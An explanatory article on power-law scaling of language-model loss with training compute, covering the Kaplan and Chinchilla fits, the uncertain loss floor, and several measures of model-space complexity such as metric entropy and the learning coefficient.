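# Power-law scaling of neural network loss with training compute, and what it implies about the complexity of the model space

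## Loss, compute and power laws

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's prediction error to the network's size, the amount of training data, or the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In language models, the error falls smoothly as these quantities grow, approximately as a power law. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted such a curve over eight orders of magnitude of computation. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues found a similar form in networks for images, video and mathematics problems. Developers use these curves to decide how large a network to train on a given budget. Researchers still disagree about why the curves have this shape.

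### Networks, parameters and tokens

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a parameter called a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum, for instance "output 1 if the sum is above zero, otherwise 0". A large network stacks many neurons in layers, with the outputs of one layer used as inputs to the next. Once every parameter has a value, the function is fixed.

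Training is a search for parameter values that give good predictions, usually starting from random values. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that is higher when the predictions are worse. It then calculates, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. This procedure is called gradient descent, and a large run repeats it many thousands of times.

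*Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next word. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues used contained 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Training requires no human labels, because the correct next word is already in the text.

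### Cross-entropy loss and its floor

The usual loss for language models is the cross-entropy. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. If the text above continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, and if it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, in nats per token (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The average on unseen text is the one that matters, since a network can also lower its loss on its training text by memorising it.

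For example, suppose a source emits A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, independently each time. A model that assigns probability q to A has an average loss of −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

| Probability the model gives to A | Average loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.140 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.429 |

Predicting the true probability gives the lowest possible loss, 0.500 nats, which is the entropy of the source. Overconfidence raises the loss so much that a model giving A a probability of 0.99 does worse than one giving each outcome a probability of 0.5.

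The minimum is the irreducible loss, which equals the entropy of the source, a measure of its randomness. Whatever a model loses on top of that is its excess loss, and it equals a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the split as an exact identity that holds for any model:

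loss = entropy of the data + KL divergence between the data and the model

Only the second term, the excess loss, depends on the model, so only that term can shrink with scale. For text, though, the floor depends on how much of the preceding text the model can see. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that extra context never increases the entropy of the next token, so a longer context can lower the floor but not raise it.

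Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so researchers estimate the floor by fitting a curve to the losses of many models and finding where it levels off. To interpret the fitted constant as the entropy of the data, Henighan and colleagues assume that an infinitely large network of the kind tested could match the data's distribution exactly, given unlimited data. Their image results fit this interpretation well. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the curve against network size gave a floor of 3.12 nats per token, and the curve against compute gave 3.13. For mathematics problems, the two floors matched much less closely, at 0.28 and 0.14, and they suspect that a training setting distorted the results. They could not get a meaningful estimate for language from the models of 2020.

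### Training compute

Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs. For a network with N parameters that trains on D tokens,

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the number of operations that training performs on each weight for each token. To make its prediction, the network multiplies the weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. The backward pass then calculates how the loss responds to the weight and how it responds to the incoming number. The second result lets the calculation continue into the previous layer. Each takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass adds four operations. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the same total from the rules for multiplying matrices.

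In their university lecture *Scaling*, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) apply the rule to Llama, a language model with 65.2 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 5.48 × 10²³ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one graphics processor would need about 43 years, and 256 of them would need about two months. The real run took about 1.02 million processor-hours, compared with an ideal 0.38 million, partly because processors sit idle while they wait for data from one another. Compute in a scaling law is the number of operations, so it does not include these extra processor-hours.

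The rule leaves out much of the compute used for attention, in which a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) compares each token with others in the text. According to How To Scale Your Model, if a network represents each token by a list of about 8,000 numbers, attention compute exceeds the rest only when the text reaches about 64,000 tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks, N must count only the parameters active for a given token. Kaplan and colleagues also did not count the parameters in the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because the curves were cleaner without them.

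Loss depends on both the amount of training compute and how it is split between model size and training data. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 60 billion parameters on half a trillion tokens, but the two will generally end at different losses. The split with the lowest loss for a given amount of compute is called compute-optimal. To find it, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. A curve of loss against compute normally shows the loss at the compute-optimal split for each amount of compute.

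### Power laws

Two quantities follow a power law when one is proportional to a fixed power of the other. For excess loss and compute, this gives

L = E + k / C^a

where L is the loss, E the irreducible loss, a the exponent and k the coefficient. The exponent sets how fast the excess loss falls. The coefficient sets how large it is at any given budget. The mark of a power law is that multiplying the compute by some factor always multiplies the excess loss by the same factor, wherever on the curve one starts.

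Taking logarithms of the excess loss gives

log(L − E) = log k − a log C

which is the equation of a straight line. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the excess loss therefore falls along a line with slope −a, and a change in k moves the line up or down without tilting it. The total loss does not do this. Take an invented case in which the floor is 2 nats, the exponent is 1/6 and the excess loss starts at 1 nat:

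| Compute (relative) | Excess loss | Total loss | Slope of the excess loss | Slope of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.167 | −0.056 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.167 | −0.033 |
| 4,096 | 0.25 | 2.25 | −0.167 | −0.019 |
| 262,144 | 0.125 | 2.125 | −0.167 | −0.010 |

On a log-log plot, the slope of the total loss is the true slope multiplied by the share of the loss that is still excess. As that share shrinks, the curve flattens, even though the underlying law hasn't changed. The bend is easy to miss over a short stretch, and a straight line fitted to the total loss gives an exponent that is too small. Subtracting a wrong estimate of the floor also distorts the fit, because the plotted line then curves one way or the other.

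Published exponents depend on whether the fit includes a floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss with no floor and got an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, while noting that the trend "must flatten out eventually". Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fit a floor and argue for an exponent of 1/6. The first exponent is the slope of the total loss, and the second is the slope of the loss above the floor. In the first row of the table, the total loss falls with a slope of 0.056 under a law with exponent 1/6.

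Loss falls slowly with compute under both exponents. Halving a quantity that falls as C^(−a) requires multiplying the compute by 2^(1/a). For the exponent of 0.05, which describes the total loss in a fit without a floor, that factor is 2²⁰, or about a million. For the exponent of 1/6, which describes only the excess loss, it is 2⁶, or 64. Each further halving requires the same factor again, so cutting the excess loss to a quarter takes 4,096 times the compute. Doubling the compute lowers the total loss by about 3 per cent in the first case and the excess loss by about 11 per cent in the second.

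A network can become much more capable even when its loss falls slowly. Henighan and colleagues retrained image models of increasing size to recognise objects. Recognition kept improving along a power law even at sizes where the loss on the original task was close to its floor, so the last small part of the excess loss may hold much useful information.

With exponents this small, a modest change in the coefficient k greatly changes the compute needed to reach a given loss. If a better design cuts k by a tenth and leaves an exponent of 1/6 unchanged, reaching the same excess loss takes only 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, of the compute. But the value of k has no deep meaning. Kaplan and colleagues point out that their constants depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens. Changing the unit of loss from nats to bits also changes k, but not the exponent. This is one reason theorists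 looking for something fundamental in these curves have mostly studied the exponent.

### Model space and the prior over functions

Some explanations of the power law are based on the set of functions that a network can represent. That set is too large to list for any useful network, but it is small enough to list for a single neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. There are sixteen ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to the four possible input pairs, and this neuron can produce six of them.

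| Function | Weights that produce it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Both negative | 1/4 |
| 1 if at least one input is 1 | Both positive | 1/4 |
| Copy the first input | First positive, second negative, first larger in size | 1/8 |
| 1 only if the first input is 1 and the second is 0 | First positive, second negative, second larger in size | 1/8 |
| Copy the second input | First negative, second positive, second larger in size | 1/8 |
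| 1 only if the second input is 1 and the first is 0 | First negative, second positive, first larger in size | 1/8 |

The model space of a network is the set of functions it can represent under some setting of its parameters. This neuron's model space contains six functions, and "1 only if both inputs are 1" is not one of them.

The prior over functions is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes a given function. The last column of the table shows the prior when both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Under this prior, "always 0" is twice as likely as "copy the first input".

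The same unevenness appears with more inputs. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) considers a neuron of this kind with n inputs and random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative. It proves that the number of the 2ⁿ possible inputs the neuron maps to 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, so each count has probability 2⁻ⁿ. With two inputs, the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 each have probability 1/4. Only one function has a count of 0, so its probability is 1/4, while two functions have a count of 1, and their probabilities add up to 1/4. With seven inputs there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ conceivable functions, which is too many to list, so researchers have to sample the prior.

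Training picks one function out of the model space, and the exponent measures how quickly extra compute improves the pick. A small exponent might therefore be a sign of a vast space, or of a prior that favours the wrong part of it. Whether the exponent reveals how complex the model space is depends partly on which of several exact senses of "complex" is meant, and also on whether the exponent comes from the network at all. Liu and Gore say the mainstream view traces the exponent to patterns in the data, but they trace it to generic features of the architecture and of training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without supplying a full causal mechanism.

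A brain also gets better at prediction with experience, which raises the question of whether its loss follows the same kind of curve as a network's, and whether that curve would be higher, lower or differently sloped. A single brain would give at most one point, and estimating a slope would take several. Even one point would require measuring the brain's loss on the same data and counting its operations.

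## The measured law relating loss to compute

To measure a scaling law, researchers train networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, record each network's final loss, and fit a formula to the results. The first large study varied the amount of data. Later studies varied model size and data together and worked out the effect of compute from those.

### The first curves

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used about 50 years of processor time to train networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took subsets of each dataset, roughly doubling the size each time, and searched for the model size that did best on each subset. Their curves relate error to data, not to compute. The networks were small by later standards. The image classifiers had between 89,000 and 121 million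 parameters, and the largest speech network had 193 million.

Error fell as a power law of the amount of data in all four domains.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | Cross-entropy | 0.066 |
| Predicting characters | Cross-entropy | 0.094 |
| Translation | Share of wrong tokens | 0.128 |
| Speech recognition | Share of wrong characters | 0.299 |
| Image classification | Cross-entropy | 0.35 |
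| Image classification | First guess wrong | 0.309 |
| Image classification | First five guesses all wrong | 0.488 |

Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. The measured exponents were smaller and differed from task to task, but they barely changed with network design. Two quite different architectures for predicting words had the same exponent to within 1 per cent. A different training algorithm for the character models lowered the whole curve by about 5 per cent and left the slope almost unchanged. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better designs change the coefficient and that the exponent probably depends on the problem or its data. The exponent also depends on how one measures error, since the last two rows of the table have different exponents but come from the same image networks and the same data.

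Kaplan and colleagues extended the method to transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted a separate law for each quantity that could limit performance, with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, if data and training time are ample. The shape of the network mattered little at a fixed size. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

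Kaplan and colleagues used one batch size for most of their runs. From each run's compute, they estimated the minimum compute that would have reached the same loss with much smaller batches. The exponent of 0.050 applies to this estimated minimum.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the separate laws with one formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

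L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The term A / N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, N, and B / D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens, D. The formula is usually called Chinchilla, after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions.

The fit used models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens. A program searched for the five constants that minimized the total mismatch between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. It measured mismatch with the Huber loss, which gives large misses less weight than squared error does, so a few failed runs cannot dominate the fit.

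Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split of compute in two ways without using the formula. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. In the other, they took the lowest loss any training curve reached at each level of compute. Both methods gave a best model size that grows roughly as the square root of compute. The formula gave slightly slower growth, with an exponent of 0.46, so the estimates differ greatly at large budgets.

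Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced this disagreement to a fitting error. They recovered 240 of the runs from a published figure, reading model size and compute budget from each dot's position and loss from its colour. When they refitted the formula, they got different constants that matched the data much better. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their program had averaged the mismatch over the runs instead of adding it up, which made the search stop before it reached the best values. Their paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself shifts the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

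The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues uses losses read from colours, which are accurate only to about 0.01 nats. It also leaves out five runs with very little data for their model size, which the formula fitted badly. They estimate a standard error of 0.02 for each exponent and 0.03 for the floor. The coefficient B is much less certain, at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

### Deriving the compute exponent

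The Chinchilla formula does not contain compute, but it implies a law for compute once N and D are chosen well. With C = 6ND, a fixed budget leaves only one free choice, because a model with N parameters can train on D = C / (6N) tokens. Substituting this into the formula gives

L − E = A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

A larger N shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, since a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The lowest loss is at the N where the derivative is zero. Differentiating with respect to N and multiplying through by N gives

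α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

At the best split, then, the two parts of the excess loss stay in a constant ratio, whatever the budget. Solving for N and then for D gives

N = G × (C / 6)^(β / (α + β))

D = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^(α / (α + β))

where G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β)). To get the loss, raise this N to the power −α. The term A / N^α is then proportional to C^(−αβ / (α + β)). The data term is a constant multiple of it and falls at the same rate, so their sum does too:

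L − E = k / C^a, with a = αβ / (α + β)

The exponent a also satisfies 1/a = 1/α + 1/β, so it is always smaller than both α and β. If α and β are equal, a is half their value. Loss falls more slowly with compute than with parameters or data alone because additional compute must be split between a larger model and more data.

The table shows this calculation for both sets of constants. The last four rows use a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the budget of both Chinchilla and Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters.

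| | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E (nats) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Exponent α for parameters | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent β for data | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent a for compute | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Compute needed to halve the excess loss | 88 times | 49 times |
| Best number of parameters | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
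| Excess loss (nats) | 0.225 | 0.157 |
| Total loss (nats) | 1.92 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. This allocation is close to optimal under the refitted constants but far from optimal under the original ones. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task that Hoffmann and colleagues tried, so the advice to train smaller models on more data was sound even though the published constants were inaccurate. Liu and Gore's proposed exponent of 1/6, or 0.167, lies between the two values in the table.

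### Why Kaplan's exponent is so much smaller

Most of the gap between Kaplan's 0.05 and the values of 0.155 and 0.178 comes from the floor, which Kaplan and colleagues did not subtract. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. Over that range, the total loss under the refitted law falls from 3.03 to 2.22 nats. On logarithmic axes, a straight line between those two points has a slope of 0.050, which matches Kaplan's exponent. The original constants give 0.051. The same losses can therefore yield an exponent of 0.05 or 0.18, depending on whether the floor is subtracted.

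Fits without a floor are still common. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists published compute exponents from such fits, including 0.048 and 0.052 for separate model families. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits a straight line to the logarithm of the total loss. In experiments with one-variable laws, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found that leaving out the floor can reduce the fitted exponent by more than half (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026).

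The floor does not explain the whole difference between the two results. At 10¹⁷ operations, a budget within Kaplan's range but below Hoffmann's, the refitted formula gives a slope of about 0.10 for the total loss, whereas Kaplan's line has the same slope throughout. The runs also differed in ways that matter most for small models. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. Kaplan and colleagues also left the token tables, called embedding parameters, out of their counts, and these make up a large share of a small model.

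The training schedules differed as well. Training usually makes smaller and smaller changes to the parameters towards the end of a run, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the loss measured partway through a long schedule is higher than the final loss of a run designed to stop at that point, so short training looks less effective than it is.

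These differences are clearest in the advice on how to spend compute. Kaplan's optimal model size grows as C^0.73, so most extra compute should go to parameters, while Hoffmann's grows roughly as C^0.5. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced this gap in their own runs just by including or excluding the embedding parameters, an explanation that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) had already proposed.

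### How well the formulas fit

Functions other than a power law could also fit a smoothly falling loss curve. Barkeshli and colleagues compared the power law with an exponential decay towards a floor, which has the same number of adjustable constants. They trained small transformers on ordinary text and on simpler artificial sequences, then fitted the loss against the amount of data with the number of parameters fixed, and against the number of parameters with the amount of data fixed. In the data fits, the squared error of the power law was 50 to 100 times smaller than that of the exponential. In the parameter fits, it was 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception.

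This test rules out an exponential, which was never likely to fit. An exponential falls almost entirely within one characteristic range of scale, while the measured curve keeps falling across several orders of magnitude. The test is weaker evidence against formulas that resemble a power law over the measured range and depart from it later.

The Chinchilla formula has a more specific weakness, which is that it treats parameters and data as independent: doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption on two large grids of runs and found that it fails. Increasing both quantities lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate improvements. As a result, the Chinchilla formula is accurate in the middle of the grid and errs by several per cent at the corners, where a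 model is very large for its data or very small for it. They propose raising the sum to a further power:

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. On their own grid, for models and datasets both larger than any in the fit, the average error fell from 5.17 to 0.70 per cent. On the other grid it fell only from 2.46 to 2.31 per cent.

With this change, the excess loss is still a power law in compute, but its exponent becomes kαβ / (α + β). The derivation above still applies because the split that minimises the sum inside the brackets also minimises its k-th power.

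Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, derived a formula called Farseer from about 1,000 language models. In this formula, the exponent for data changes with the size of the model. The best ratio of tokens to parameters rises steadily with compute, and in general no single exponent describes the compute-optimal curve at all scales. On runs outside the fitted range, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's average error was 0.50 per cent, compared with 2.68 per cent for the Chinchilla formula.

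Videau and colleagues did not reproduce Farseer's advantage over Chinchilla. When they fitted every formula with the same program, Farseer had larger errors than Chinchilla in six of eight tests on the full grids, although it did better when they fitted only the low-compute runs. Li and colleagues had used a step-by-step fitting method designed for Farseer, so the disagreement may be about how to fit the formula's many constants rather than about its form.

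These percentages are relative to the total loss, so they understate the error relative to the excess loss, the part that scaling can remove. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, a compute-optimal model trained with 10²³ operations has a loss of 2.03 nats, of which only 0.21 is excess. An error of 1 per cent in the total is therefore nearly 10 per cent of the excess.

### The uncertain floor

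The floor is the hardest constant to estimate, because every run's loss is above it. The two sets of Chinchilla constants show how poorly the total loss determines the floor. The third row below uses the compute budget of Chinchilla and Gopher, and the last row uses a budget 100 times larger.

| Compute | Total loss, original constants | Total loss, refit | Excess loss, original constants | Excess loss, refit |
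|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.02 | 3.03 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| 3 × 10²¹ | 2.20 | 2.22 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 5.76 × 10²³ | 1.92 | 1.97 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 5.76 × 10²⁵ | 1.80 | 1.89 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The two curves differ by less than 1 per cent in the first two rows, which span Hoffmann's nine budgets, and separate only when extended to larger budgets. The original curve has a lower floor and a smaller exponent than the refit. The refit predicts a loss of 1.89 nats at the largest budget in the table, while the original constants predict the same loss at about a thirty-seventh of that compute.

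The same trade-off appears outside language modeling. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits the Chinchilla formula to networks trained on the sprays of particles produced in collisions. The fit used 136 points, and its quality barely changed when the floor was placed anywhere from 0 to about 0.2, because a different exponent for data compensated for the change.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured this ambiguity in *Ambiguous Fits*. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to each of four published sets of runs, using a close version of the standard procedure. Then they looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss, depending on the dataset.

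Part of that spread arose because the standard search procedure missed the best possible fit by between 2 and 180 per cent. Better searching does not remove the problem, because on an artificial dataset, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75 in the compute they implied. A published exponent with a narrow error bar may therefore describe just one of many curves that fit the data equally well.

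Measuring the floor directly would take too much compute. Under the refitted constants, reducing the excess loss to 0.01 nats would take about 3 × 10³⁰ operations, five million times the compute used to train Chinchilla.

### Forecasts at larger scales

Researchers measure the loss of each finished run directly. The lowest loss at a given compute budget is nearly a direct measurement, because they train models both smaller and larger than the best size and interpolate between them. They infer the exponent from many such points, so its value depends on the formula they fit, and they extrapolate to estimate the floor.

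A stricter test of the procedure is to publish a forecast before the large run finishes. The open-source group Marin did this in 2026 with its Delphi family of models. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of these models, the group fitted a law to smaller runs and used it to predict the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. Training that model took 10²³ operations, 300 times more compute than the runs used for the forecast, and its final loss was within 0.2 per cent of the prediction.

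This is good evidence that the smooth trend continues over a further factor of 300, at least when the design and training method change with scale according to a fixed recipe. It is weaker evidence for any particular exponent, because curves with different floors and exponents can pass through the same point. The largest runs in Videau and colleagues' own grid used about 10²² operations, fewer than Delphi's. Li and colleagues say that training a state-of-the-art language model often takes more than 10²⁵ operations, so applying the Delphi curve to such models requires extending it by at least another factor of 100.

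## What the complexity of a model space can mean

Treating a scaling exponent as a sign of a complex model space requires a definition of complexity that predicts the speed of learning. At least five quantities are called complexity: the number of parameters, the number of distinct functions, metric entropy, the learning coefficient and description length. They can differ by many orders of magnitude for the same network, and they lead to learning curves of different shapes.

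### Parameters and distinct functions

The number of parameters is the easiest measure of a model space's complexity to find, and the least informative. If a network has a million weights but its last step multiplies everything by zero, every setting of the weights computes the constant function 0, so the model space has one member. A less extreme example is a chain of 100 neurons, each of which multiplies its input by one weight. The chain multiplies its input by the product of the 100 weights, so it can only compute straight lines through the origin, which a single weight could produce.

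Counting distinct functions avoids this mistake, but the count is usually infinite if the parameters are real numbers. It is finite if the inputs are few, as with the two-input neuron and its six functions, or if the parameters have limited precision. A network with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power 1.12 × 10¹² possible settings, so it can compute at most that many functions.

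Many of those settings compute the same function. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, and a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ orderings. But counting all these orderings as one reduces the logarithm of the count by only about 8,500 bits, out of 16 million for a layer with a million 16-bit weights.

A class with one parameter can be far richer than the chain with 100. Suppose the output is 1 if sin(αx) is negative and 0 otherwise. With α = 2π × 0.71875, the inputs 1, 2, 4 and 8 get the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1. In binary, 0.71875 is 0.10111. Each doubling of the input shifts these digits one place to the left, and the sign of the sine depends on the first digit after the point. We can therefore give the inputs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on any labels by choosing the binary digits of α/2π.

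Such a class has an infinite VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, meaning that there is no limit to the number of inputs it can label in every possible way. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) extends the trick to sounds and images, using a smooth function with a single adjustable number. The trick works because a real number has endless digits, which can hold an unlimited amount of information.

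### Metric entropy

Metric entropy is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member of a class to within a tolerance ε. One function can approximate all those within ε of it, so the metric entropy of an infinite class can be finite. Its most important property is how it grows as ε shrinks.

For the constant functions with values between 0 and 1, 50 evenly spaced constants are enough at a tolerance of 0.01, so the metric entropy at that tolerance is ln 50, or 3.9 nats. Halving the tolerance doubles the number of constants, which adds only 0.7 nats. With k parameters of this kind, each halving adds 0.7k nats.

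Another model space contains all curves on the interval from 0 to 1 that start at 0 and never have a slope steeper than 1. If the interval is cut into pieces of width ε, there are 2^(1/ε) zigzags that start at 0 and rise or fall by ε across each piece, and every curve in the space stays within ε of at least one of them. The metric entropy is therefore at most 0.69/ε, or 69 nats at a tolerance of 0.01 and 139 nats at 0.005. Here halving the tolerance doubles the metric entropy, because more detail must be specified along the whole curve.

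In general, the metric entropy of functions of d inputs with s bounded derivatives grows as ε^(−d/s), so it grows faster with more inputs and more slowly with more smoothness.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, measures complexity by volume in parameter space. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains informally that the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within δ of the lowest the network can reach shrinks as δ^λ when δ approaches zero, where λ is called the learning coefficient. A small λ means that this volume shrinks slowly, so many settings still qualify when δ is very small.

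In a regular model with k parameters, every small change to the parameters changes the predictions. The region of good settings is then an ellipsoid whose width in each of the k directions is proportional to √δ. Its volume is proportional to δ^(k/2), so λ = k/2. In a singular model, such as a neural network, some changes don't affect the predictions, at least to a first approximation. The region is wider in those directions, and λ is less than k/2.

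A single neuron shows the effect. Let it output a × tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped function that is zero at zero. If the correct output is always zero, the neuron is correct whenever a or b is zero, and the excess loss is roughly (ab)². With a and b each between −1 and 1, about 5.6 per cent of all settings have an excess below 0.0001, compared with only 0.008 per cent in a regular model with excess a² + b². The neuron has λ = 1/2, although it has two parameters. If the correct output is instead a nonzero curve of the form a × tanh(bx), only particular values of a and b fit it, and λ = 1.

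The value of λ thus depends on what the network has to learn. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) describes λ as the complexity of a class of models relative to the true distribution, and also defines a local version for the neighbourhood of a single parameter setting. Mathematicians know λ exactly in only a few cases. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists exact results for deep linear networks, such as the chain of 100 weights, and derives an upper bound for three-layer networks with smooth activation functions. For larger networks, researchers estimate λ numerically.

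### Description length

Description length is a property of a single function or dataset, whereas the first four quantities are properties of a whole class of functions, or of a class and a target. The shortest possible description length is the Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the object. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that changing the programming language alters this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object.

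A prior over functions also defines a description length for each function, because an efficient code assigns shorter codewords to more probable functions. Under the prior in the first section, the two-input neuron computes "always 0" with probability 1/4, so the codeword for that function can be 2 bits long. "Copy the first input" has probability 1/8 and takes 3 bits. A code that treated all six functions as equally likely would use about 2.6 bits for each.

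The useful description length of a parameter depends on the amount of data. One can determine a regular parameter from n examples only to a precision of about 1/√n, so there is no point in recording more than about ½ log₂ n bits of it. For a million examples, that is about 10 bits.

The table applies all five measures to the examples above. For the network that always outputs 0, the target function is also 0 everywhere. For the sine family, the inputs are the first m powers of two, and λ refers to a smooth version in which the learner sees sin(αx) with added noise.

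| Measure | Million weights, always 0 | Chain of 100 weights | Sine family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Distinct functions | 1 | Infinitely many | 2ᵐ |
| Metric entropy (nats) | 0 | About ln(1/ε) | 0.69m |
| Learning coefficient λ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Description length of one function | A few bits | About ½ log₂ n bits | About m bits |

### From volume to learning speed

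A single calculation turns most of these measures into a speed of learning. Consider a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for each function, predicts with the weighted average of them all, and shifts weight towards the functions that have predicted well. Suppose the functions with excess loss below δ have a total starting probability of V(δ). The learner's average always gives the data at least V(δ) times the probability that this good group gives. Its total excess loss over n examples is therefore at most

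nδ + ln(1/V(δ))

for whichever δ makes the sum smallest. The first term is the price of settling for a slightly wrong function, and the second is the price of finding one. If the class has M equally likely functions and one is exactly right, δ can be zero, and the total never exceeds ln M, however many examples arrive. For the six functions of the two-input neuron, that is 1.8 nats for all time. Solomonoff's error bound applies the same reasoning to all computer programs.

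When V(δ) shrinks as δ^λ, the best choice is δ = λ/n, and the total grows as λ ln n. Each new example therefore adds about λ/n, which is the excess loss at that point. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) credits Watanabe with proving that, for Bayesian learning, the leading term is λ ln n for the complexity and λ/n for the error on new data. A regular model with k parameters has λ = k/2, so its excess loss is k/(2n).

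The simplest case to check is a coin that lands heads with probability p. A learner who estimates p from n tosses has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/n. For small errors, the excess loss is the squared error divided by 2p(1 − p), so on average it is 1/(2n), or 0.0005 nats after 1,000 tosses. The chain of 100 weights approaches the same excess loss as n grows, because it also has λ = 1/2. A regular model with 100 parameters would have an excess loss of 0.05 nats with the same n.

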